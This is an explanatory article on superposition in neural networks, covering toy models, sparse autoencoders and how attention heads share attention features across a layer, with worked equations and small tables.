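# Superposition in attention heads and across layers

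## What superposition means and how attention heads and layers work

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's computation piece by piece. Researchers in the field wanted to explain why most neurons in a large language model seem to respond to several unrelated things rather than one recognisable thing. Because of this, they learn rather little by inspecting neurons one at a time.

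Researchers first developed the theory of superposition for layers of neurons. Language models are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with layers of attention heads. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. A large model has many layers of each kind (GPT-3 has 96). Since 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere have asked whether behaviours overlap across attention heads as features overlap across neurons, and whether a single feature can spread over several layers.

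In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer computes for a given input. The activations are then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions. They worked with a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

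### The toy model of 2022

To see whether superposition happens at all, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Any given feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n numbers into a hidden layer h of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the network then tries to rebuild the input with the same matrix turned on its side:

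h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i receives in the hidden layer. The diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW are the squared lengths of these directions, close to 1 for features that the network represents and close to 0 for features that it drops. Each off-diagonal entry is a dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures interference, or how much an active feature j leaks into the reading of feature i.

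For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without the ReLU. With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, this linear version kept the five most important features, gave each a perpendicular direction, and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the data. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active. On sparser data, it began to represent extra features by letting directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. On dense data, a smaller network with five features and two dimensions kept two features at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

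The mathematics shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. In the linear network the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum falls when the network represents more features. The right-hand sum penalizes every overlap, positive or negative, and the penalty is large enough that a linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU and a single feature active at full strength, the overlap penalty becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlap adds nothing to this penalty because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the output for features that are present.

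### Two features on one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number. If W = [1, −1], the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero bias the network's two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When each feature is either on or off, there are four possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | exact |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | exact |
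| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | exact |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | misses both features |

If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the failure happens with probability p². In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared sharing the dimension with giving all of it to one feature and always reporting the other as absent. The total expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and much better for rare features. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

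In the same example, a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as p shrinks, but the best possible linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however sparse the features are. A researcher who tested this hidden layer with a linear probe, a linear predictor fitted to the activations, could wrongly conclude that the network had hardly stored the features.

Arrangements with more directions work and fail in the same way. If three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each active feature pushes the readings of the other two below zero, and the ReLU sets those readings to zero. But if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero. The hidden layer is then identical to that of an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

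The result depends first on having more features than dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model with equally important features, notes that directions can stay perpendicular as long as the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions, and must overlap beyond that point. The overlap can be small in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result also requires a nonlinearity to filter out interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which measures superposition in toy and trained networks, likewise found the ReLU essential for keeping reconstructions accurate once directions overlap. Finally, the result requires sparsity, because the errors that remain after filtering come mostly from features that are active together.

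Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results, and they suspected that the neat polygons were partly a quirk of their set-up.

### Why polysemanticity is not enough

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. People often treat polysemanticity and superposition as synonyms, but although superposition produces polysemantic neurons, neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose there are two neurons and two features, with one feature along each neuron's axis. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But this isn't superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

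For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than by neurons. On their definition, which they take from earlier work, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. If the directions overlap but the values can't be recovered, information has only been lost. Showing the stronger claim in the name, that a layer holds more features than dimensions, also requires counting the recoverable features.

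Polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights happened to place several features on the same neuron in such a network, and training left them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real language model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from accidents of this kind. Similarly, an attention head might do several different jobs because of overlap, because the head is an unhelpful unit of analysis, or because it has ample capacity for all of them.

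### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each layer then reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. The running total at each token position, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

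A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron in an MLP layer applies its own nonlinear function. The residual stream has no nonlinearity and no preferred axes, so one could rotate it, and rotate all the matrices that read from or write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written into the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream is therefore where one would most expect features to overlap.

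An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Write rᵢ for the residual stream at token i. A head multiplies rᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, multiplies the stream at token i and at each earlier token j by a matrix W_K to get keys, and scores each pair by the dot product of query and key:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q rᵢ)·(W_K rⱼ) = rᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K rⱼ

Implementations usually divide the score by a constant, which changes nothing here. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

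Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head uses these weights to average what it copies from the tokens, and writes the result back at position i:

headᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V rⱼ

W_V determines what information the head takes from a token, and W_O determines where in the residual stream that information goes. The product W_QᵀW_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines how attending there affects the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and that the model adds this sum to the residual stream.

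These formulas are nonlinear in two ways, both unlike a ReLU. First, the score is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the query token's vector and the key token's vector together and is linear in each. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this property in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Second, the softmax makes positions compete, because a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. A full account of why a head attended to one word must therefore include why it did not attend to the rest.

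The OV side, by contrast, has no nonlinearity of its own. If researchers record the attention weights on some text and hold them fixed, the head becomes a linear map. Much of the work on transformer circuits uses this trick, called freezing the attention patterns. Freezing makes it easy to trace how information moves, but it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does.

The split between the two circuits also limits what a single head can do. The current token affects how strongly the head attends to an earlier token, but not what the head copies from it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that heads in a model with one attention layer and no neurons mostly implement skip-trigrams, rules of the form "token A earlier, token B now, so predict C". Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV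 circuit raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the OV circuit receives only the vector at "keep", it can't distinguish "in" from "at", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found errors of this kind in the weights of their trained models.

### Dictionaries and their scores

In a toy model the experimenter knows the features. In a trained language model nobody does, and researchers have to estimate them. Their main instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations h from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which must be zero on any given input:

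z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

U and D are learned matrices, b and c are offsets, and σ is a ReLU or a similar function. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. The researcher picks the length of z in advance, so a dictionary with a million entries is not evidence that the model has a million features. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the candidates are real features either. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design recovered nearly all of the directions on the same kind of data.

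A transcoder has the same sparse middle layer as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore stands in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point. This helps in tracing cause and effect through MLP layers. With ordinary SAEs, an earlier feature's influence on a later one passes through the neurons' nonlinearity and changes with every input. Between two transcoders, the direct influence is the earlier feature's strength times a fixed number computed from the weights. That number describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the layer well, and the evidence on how well transcoders do this is mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues, who introduced transcoders for this purpose, found them as good as SAEs or better on several small models. The paper on Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's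 Gemma models, reported that they did worse than SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Related designs cover several layers at once, including the crosscoder, whose features read from and write to more than one layer.

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of dictionary features active on each token. If an average of 40 entries of z are nonzero per token, L0 is 40, whether the dictionary has ten thousand entries or ten million. A lower L0 gives a person fewer features to inspect but usually makes the reconstruction worse. L0 also affects which features the dictionary finds. In experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that the survey covers, dictionaries blended correlated features into one when L0 was too low and learned other, uninformative mixtures when it was too high.

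Papers usually report accuracy as normalised MSE, the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the original. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the average every time; one minus the score is the share of variance explained. Comparing two dictionaries by this number makes sense only at a similar L0, since a dictionary can nearly always improve its accuracy by switching on more features. The measure also weights a direction by how much it varies, regardless of how much the model uses it. In one model, Braun and colleagues found that an SAE had 593 dictionary entries clustered around a single high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

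### From neurons to heads and layers

The extension of superposition from neurons to attention heads began with a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), in which Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan suggested that something analogous happens in attention layers. Their unit was the attention feature, a relationship between a pair of tokens that may correspond to a combination of heads, whereas the unit in a neuron-based account would be a single direction. In this picture, the imagined larger model has one head for each elementary act of moving information, and the real layer fits, say, five such acts into two heads. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a later note that took up the proposal, described superposition in heads as "less understood" than superposition in activations, but suggested that an attention block could conceivably implement more behaviours than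 it has heads.

The analogy between neurons and heads is not straightforward. A neuron outputs a single number, so counting neurons is the same as counting dimensions, but a head works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions. A layer with twelve 64-dimensional heads has 768 dimensions in total, so it could carry many more attention features than heads without the kind of shortage in the toy model. Each head also has its own limit, since 64 dimensions cannot keep more than 64 independent pairs of query and key features fully apart. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives a first look at what happens past that limit. In a small trained model, most of the head's internal directions still matched a single feature, and the surplus features mainly shared the weakest direction. This crowding within a head is different from one feature being spread over several heads.

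It is also unclear what in an attention head would do the job of the ReLU. In the toy model, each output has its own threshold, which removes interference feature by feature. A head instead multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax that compares positions, and then copies information linearly. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) points out that earlier results on how many features a network can compute in superposition concern MLPs, so they offer limited help here. The paper analyzes the channel between queries and keys and finds that splitting the work among many small heads can reduce interference there.

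Layers raise a separate difficulty because the residual stream keeps what they write. If a feature is visible at ten successive layers, one layer may have written it and the rest passed it on unchanged, or all ten may have produced it jointly, with no single layer holding all of it. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features a network could hold jointly across layers, and no such bound is possible until someone specifies which dimensions, across which layers, to count. It is also unclear what "more features than heads" would mean, since a head is neither one dimension nor one threshold, and what observation would distinguish a feature that several layers compute together from one that a single layer computes and the others pass on.

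## The case that heads store attention features as neurons store features

The most direct way to extend superposition to attention is to treat heads like neurons, so that a layer acts like a larger one with a head for every attention feature. Jermyn, Olah and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this in 2023. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University, turned the proposal into a hypothesis with two predictions. A single attention feature, which the group calls an "attention unit", should be spread over several heads, and a single head should contain parts of several features.

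Both predictions have to hold, because neither is enough on its own. Several heads could share one job in a layer with capacity to spare, and one head could do several jobs without help from any other. Applied to heads, the neuron theory also requires more attention features than heads.

He, Wang and colleagues point to three observations in trained models. Earlier researchers had found "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and the same heads also complete acronyms and copy words. An attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 had failed for more than 90% of them, and most neurons are similarly hard to interpret. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on the output of attention layers had found features that several heads contribute to.

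These observations fit the hypothesis but also other explanations. A successor head with four functions matches the prediction about single heads, but it doesn't show whether the layer has too few heads. The failures in GPT-2 are even weaker evidence. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) notes that a head that looks uninterpretable may have several functions, be one part of a circuit spread over many heads, or be the wrong unit to study.

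If the hypothesis is right, a single head's attention pattern would mix the patterns of several features, and anyone tracing a model's computation would be misled by reading it as the explanation of any one of them. He, Wang and colleagues also raise the puzzle of why induction heads, which predict "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in the text, mostly work alone. Nobody has explained why some attention features have a head nearly to themselves and others don't.

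### Five heads squeezed into two

Nobody knows the true attention features of a trained language model, so Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly built a toy model in which they chose the features themselves. They described it in Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, after it turned out that an earlier example based on skip-trigrams could be explained more simply.

The imagined larger layer has five heads, one for each attention feature. The researchers drew random OV weights for each head and kept them fixed. For every training example, they filled a residual stream of several tokens with random numbers and drew a new random attention pattern for each head. The patterns and OV weights were highly sparse, with most entries zero. The researchers applied the five heads to the stream, then a ReLU, to get the target output.

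The small model has two heads and learns only a mixing matrix M with two rows and five columns. It receives the five attention patterns as input and uses M to blend them into two. It uses the same M to blend the five sets of OV weights into two. It then applies the two blended heads to the stream, followed by a ReLU. Training reduces the mean squared error between the model's output and the target.

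Write X for the stream, with one row per token, Aᵢ for the attention pattern of true head i, and Wᵢ for its OV weights (a whole matrix here, where Wᵢ in the 2022 toy model was a single direction). The target is

Y = ReLU(Σᵢ Aᵢ X Wᵢ)

Head k of the small model has the blended pattern Σᵢ Mₖᵢ Aᵢ and the blended OV weights Σⱼ Mₖⱼ Wⱼ. Multiplying these out and adding up the two heads gives

Y′ = ReLU(Σₖ (Σᵢ Mₖᵢ Aᵢ) X (Σⱼ Mₖⱼ Wⱼ))

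= ReLU(Σᵢ,ⱼ (MᵀM)ᵢⱼ Aᵢ X Wⱼ)

The small model would reproduce the target exactly if MᵀM were the identity matrix, but M has only two rows, so it can't be. The matrix WᵀW in the network of Elhage and colleagues is not the identity for the same reason. MᵀM therefore plays the same role in the attention model as WᵀW does in the neuron model. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each pattern carries its own content. A nonzero off-diagonal entry (i, j) means that pattern i also carries content j, so the kind of information that head j should copy moves between tokens that only head i should connect.

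*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) makes the parallel closer by treating WᵀW in the original toy model as the effective weights of a very simple circuit, which should connect each feature only to itself. Unwanted connections, which the paper calls interference weights, arise because the circuit has to pass through too few dimensions. In the attention model, the circuit should connect each pattern to its own content, and the two heads are the bottleneck.

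### The geometry of the five features

Each column of M holds two numbers, so the five features can appear as five points on a plane. Anthropic's researchers reported that the plot showed "a striking geometry", strongly reminiscent of the 2022 results, but did not name the shape in words. A regular pentagon, which five sparse features formed in the 2022 model, can still illustrate how such an arrangement would work. If the columns of M have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart, the first row of MᵀM is

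1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

and the other rows contain the same numbers in shifted order. Suppose that only the first pattern is active at some token, that all five kinds of content have a strength of 1, and that each true head writes to its own output dimensions. The first head's content arrives at full strength. The two contents at −0.81 should not arrive at all, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The two at 0.31 get through as errors, with a total squared error of about 0.19.

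If M instead gave two features a head each and dropped the other three, the average squared error would be 0.6, because the active feature would be missing three times out of five. Arranging four features in two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth would give an average of 0.2. The pentagon's error is only slightly lower, so a small change in the data could make a different shape better.

This arithmetic also assumes that the content is positive. If each kind of content were negative half the time, the −0.81 entries would turn some of it positive, and it would pass through the ReLU. The pentagon's average error would then be 0.75, compared with 0.3 when two features each get their own head. Anthropic's note describes the stream and weights only as random, but something in the set-up must have kept the signs from cancelling the benefit.

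### Why the OV weights had to be sparse

When the researchers made the OV weights dense, the signs of superposition tended to disappear. They gave no reason, but a possible reason, based on the formula, is that sparse patterns can't prevent interference on their own. In the attention model, an active pattern i carries some of every other head's content whether or not the other patterns are active, whereas in the neuron model feature j interferes only when it is active.

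Sparse OV weights keep leaked content apart from genuine content. If each head writes to only a few output dimensions, content leaking from head j usually falls in dimensions where head i writes nothing. The correct output there is zero, and the ReLU gives zero whenever the leak is negative. With dense OV weights, all five heads write to every dimension, so leaked and genuine content are added into a single number and a ReLU cannot separate them.

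For example, suppose each pattern is active on 5% of tokens and each head has a 5% chance of writing to a given output dimension. An output number that contains genuine content then also receives 0.43 unwanted terms on average. If every head writes to every dimension, the average rises to 4.8.

It's hard to say what the equivalent condition would be in a language model. A real attention layer adds its output to the residual stream without a ReLU, and the stream has no preferred axes along which weights could be sparse. The OV circuits would have to be sparse in the features that later layers read, and those layers would have to filter out the leaks.

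### Patterns that no softmax computed

The main limitation of the 2024 model is that it is given its attention patterns. A real head computes its pattern with a softmax over queries and keys, which the toy model doesn't have. The model shows that two heads can usefully carry five attention features when given the right blends of patterns, but leaves open whether training could find query and key weights that produce those blends.

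In some cases, no weights could produce the required attention pattern, because softmax attention is always positive. In the pentagon, for example, one row of M can be 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, so the corresponding head would need to attend to the third and fourth features' tokens with negative weight. A real layer would have to get the negative part another way, for instance by subtracting one head's output from another's.

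The model also assumes that compression is linear, since the weights of each small head are a weighted sum of the weights of the larger ones. Olah and colleagues came to doubt that this holds in general. They gave the example of a network that must multiply each of two features by two. If the features lie in opposite directions on a single dimension, one weight of 2 works for both, but adding the two original weights would wrongly give 4. They suggested that combining weights may sometimes be closer to taking the larger weight than the sum.

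Anthropic's researchers asked readers to treat the result like a preliminary experiment shared at a lab meeting. But in the follow-up *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the toy model was part of the reason they had prioritized attention superposition. They reported evidence for it in real models and named the formation of attention patterns as "the core remaining problem".

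### Heads with opposite signs

An independent toy case does include a softmax. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single attention layers to learn from examples in the prompt. In their experiment with two tasks, each prompt contains 40 examples, each with six input numbers and two answers. The layer then has to predict both answers for a new set of inputs. Each answer is a weighted sum of four of the inputs plus noise, with new weights for every prompt. Task 1 uses inputs 1 to 4, and Task 2 uses inputs 3 to 6.

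After training, each head h came down to two short lists of numbers. The list ω_h has one number per input and determines where the head attends. The list μ_h has one number per task and determines what the head does with the answers it finds there. Writing x_ℓ for the inputs of example ℓ and q for the new inputs, the head gives each example the score

score_h(ℓ) = Σₖ ω_h(k) x_ℓ(k) q(k)

and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then takes the weighted average of the examples' answers and multiplies it by μ_h(n) for task n. A "positive" head has positive ω and μ, so it attends to examples that resemble the new inputs and adds their answers. A "negative" head has negative ω and μ, so it attends to the examples that resemble the new inputs least and subtracts their answers.

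The trained layers needed both kinds. When ω is small, the attention weight on an example is roughly 1/40 plus a small part proportional to its score. The constant part only produces the plain average of all the answers, and it cancels if the heads' values of μ sum to zero for each task. What remains depends on the products

C(n, k) = Σ_h μ_h(n) ω_h(k)

which measure how much the prediction for task n relies on input k. C resembles MᵀM, since it also adds up, over heads, a number for the pattern multiplied by a number for the content. The ideal C is about 1 for inputs that the task uses and 0 for the rest. The layer then in effect carries out one step of gradient descent, a standard method of fitting a model to data, for each task.

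One positive and one negative head can do this for a single task, so 2N heads are enough to give each of N tasks its own pair. With four heads and two tasks, training produced two such pairs. With only two heads, it produced a single pair that served both tasks in the same way. In that case, ω was about 0.13 for the shared inputs and 0.12 for the others.

With three heads, all three served both tasks. Head 1 was negative for both, Head 2 was positive for both, and Head 3 was negative for Task 1 and positive for Task 2. Head 3's ω was negative on inputs 1 and 2, close to zero on inputs 3 and 4, and positive on inputs 5 and 6. Head 1 had more influence on Task 2, and Head 2 had more influence on Task 1. The trained values met the conditions on μ and C described above. The table gives a simplified set of numbers that also meets these conditions, not the trained values.

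| Head | ω, inputs 1–2 | ω, inputs 3–4 | ω, inputs 5–6 | μ, Task 1 | μ, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/9 | −1/9 | −3 | −6 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | −1/9 | 0 | 1/9 | −3 | 3 |

The prediction for Task 1 should not depend on inputs 5 and 6. Head 1 contributes (−3)(−1/9) = 1/3 to its dependence on them, and Head 3 contributes (−3)(1/9) = −1/3, so the two cancel. For inputs 1 and 2, which it should depend on, Heads 2 and 3 contribute 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 1.

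He, Pan and colleagues call this superposition, and both predictions hold, since each task uses several heads and each head serves several tasks. But there are three heads for two tasks, so heads are scarce only if each task needs its own pair, which the algebra doesn't require. Because μ must sum to zero for each task, three heads provide two independent combinations, exactly enough for two tasks. As long as ω is small, the unwanted terms cancel almost completely without sparse tasks or a ReLU, both of which the neuron model needs. With two heads there was a real shortage, and the layer learned one compromise between the tasks. The researchers expect superposition whenever the number of heads lies between 2 and 2N, but they tried only three heads with two tasks, and the learned arrangement varied between runs.

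### Sharing without a shortage

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes similar sharing in transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The correct computation for each factor is known in advance, and the factors occupy perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so their representations don't overlap. Even so, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one factor, and others contributed to several. The task fixes only the sum of the heads' contributions, so training can divide the work among them in many ways. The division depended on the number of heads, the statistics of the sequences and the course of training.

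Sharing of both kinds also occurs in a small language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. One query piece and one key piece together made heads attend to the previous token and other recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

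The head that attended most to the previous token gave it only about 60% of its attention. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, also made this head and most others in the layer attend to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, at distances that varied by head. So the previous-token behaviour was spread across several heads, and those heads also had other functions.

Bushnaq and colleagues then compared what the heads copied from recent tokens. The heads seemed to read largely separate parts of the residual stream, although the researchers considered this evidence weak. They suggested that several heads together might read more information from the previous token than any single head could. If so, this behaviour is spread over several heads because it moves a lot of information, and it would be spread out even in a layer with unused heads.

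## The case that heads working together is not superposition

Two heads may share a job because the layer has too few heads or because the job has two parts. Anthropic's first example of attention head superposition, published in May 2023, now illustrates the second possibility. In July 2023, Anthropic's researchers worked out how a model could solve the task, and then doubted that the example was attention head superposition.

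### Rules that one head cannot keep apart

For the May note, Anthropic's researchers trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. These skip-trigrams began with the same token but required different outputs. Two examples are [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5], where each number in brackets is a token. If [0] has appeared earlier, [4] follows [1] and [5] follows [2].

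The researchers called such rules "OV-incoherent". A head that attends from [1] or [2] back to [0] raises [4] and [5] by the same amount in both cases, just as the head for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" raises both "mind" and "bay" after either "in" or "at".

When the data contained more of these rules than the model had heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying one head at a time could give a misleading picture of circuits. They also saw hints of an orderly geometry in models with many rules, but their diagrams of the heads' effects soon became too complex to read, and the researchers did not yet understand the algorithm.

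### Two heads that solve the whole task

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains this using a simpler model with two heads. Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself and predicts as if the rule applied, so it raises [4] after any [1] and [5] after any [2]. If [0] is in the context, Head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, Head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of Head 0's output.

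The table shows the effect on the logits, the scores that a final softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The size of 10 is only an example.

| [0] in context? | Current token | Head 0 writes | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | [1] | +10 on [4] | [0] | nothing | +10 on [4] |
| yes | [2] | +10 on [5] | [0] | nothing | +10 on [5] |
| no | [1] | +10 on [4] | [1] | −10 on [4] | 0 |
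| no | [2] | +10 on [5] | [2] | −10 on [5] | 0 |

In a vocabulary of twelve tokens, if the right token has a logit of 10 and the other eleven have logits of 0, the right token gets a probability of 99.95%. When everything cancels, all twelve tokens are equally likely, which is the correct prediction for random text.

Together the heads apply the rule if [0] is present and otherwise predict nothing in particular. Adding a third rule, such as [0]…[3] → [6], requires one more entry in each head's OV circuit but no third head. Because all the rules share a first token, Head 1 only has to check for that token. The researchers found that two heads could handle a large number of such rules with zero loss, so the models of May 2023 had enough heads, although the rule count had suggested otherwise.

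In a full transformer, even Head 0 might be unnecessary. The current token's vector also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, and this path could predict [4] after [1]. A single head could then cancel that prediction whenever [0] was missing. The toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings (the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits), which presumably left the prediction to a head.

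Models trained on the task are messier than the table. According to Anthropic, they divide the rules between the two heads. For instance, one head could make the prediction after [1] and cancel the other head's prediction after [2], while the other head did the reverse. Each rule would then depend on both heads, and each head would take part in both rules. Both predictions of the superposition hypothesis would hold, even though two heads are enough to run the algorithm exactly.

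The researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description, at least in the strict sense in which features are directions in activation space. They later replaced the example with the model that squeezes five heads into two.

### A layer is more than a list of skip-trigrams

The May experiment compared the number of skip-trigrams with the number of heads. That comparison shows a shortage of heads only if skip-trigrams are the units an attention layer works in. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, points out that one-layer transformers cannot in general be understood as a sum of skip-trigrams, because attention to one token inhibits attention to others.

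A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that a text contains only the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and that a model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. Let a(X) be the amount by which the skip-trigrams for "X earlier, Q now" favour T over F. Correct predictions would require

a(A) + a(C) > 0 and a(B) + a(D) > 0

a(A) + a(D) < 0 and a(B) + a(C) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive number. The two in the second line contain the same four terms but add up to a negative number, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

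Two attention heads can do this together. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C and writes T, or attends to D and writes F. The second head does the same with A in place of B and with T and F swapped. In "ACQ", the second head attends to A and writes nothing, while the first attends to C and writes T. In "BCQ", the first head attends to B and writes nothing, while the second attends to C and writes F.

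One can still describe this in terms of skip-trigrams by saying that they compete for attention. But the effect of each skip-trigram then depends on which others are present, so counting them no longer gives the number of separate things the layer does. In the May task, competition between [0] and the current token makes the two-head solution possible.

### Reading two tokens with two heads

Two other researchers looked for a task that would create superposition for a different reason. The OV-incoherent rules keep the attended token the same and vary the current token. In the researchers' "OV-coherent" task, the current token is the same, but what a head should copy from one token depends on another token that it isn't attending to.

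The inputs are sequences of tokens numbered 0 to 11. In the sequences that matter, the last token is 0, exactly two earlier tokens are signal tokens from 1 to 4, and the rest are noise from 5 to 11. The two signal tokens may be the same and their order doesn't matter, so there are ten possible pairs, each with its own arbitrary correct answer. A single attention layer with two heads reached perfect accuracy after training on this task.

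Each head learned to attend almost entirely to one signal token, following a fixed order of priority. Head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 used the reverse order, starting with 1. If both heads had used the same order, they would have attended to the same token whenever the two signal tokens differed, and neither would have read the other token.

The order also carries information. Head 0 attends to 3 only when there is no 2 in the context, because otherwise it would attend to the 2. Its OV circuit can therefore leave out the answer for the pair 2 and 3.

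In the context "3…4 0", head 0 attends to 3 and supports every pair that contains 3 but not 2. Head 1 attends to 4 and supports every pair that contains 4 but not 1. If each head adds one point for each pair it supports, the scores are as follows.

| Pair | Head 0, attending to 3 | Head 1, attending to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
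| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the correct pair receives support from both heads, and this scheme picks out the right answer for all ten pairs. The researchers presented this as heads computing in superposition, with two heads handling ten pairs.

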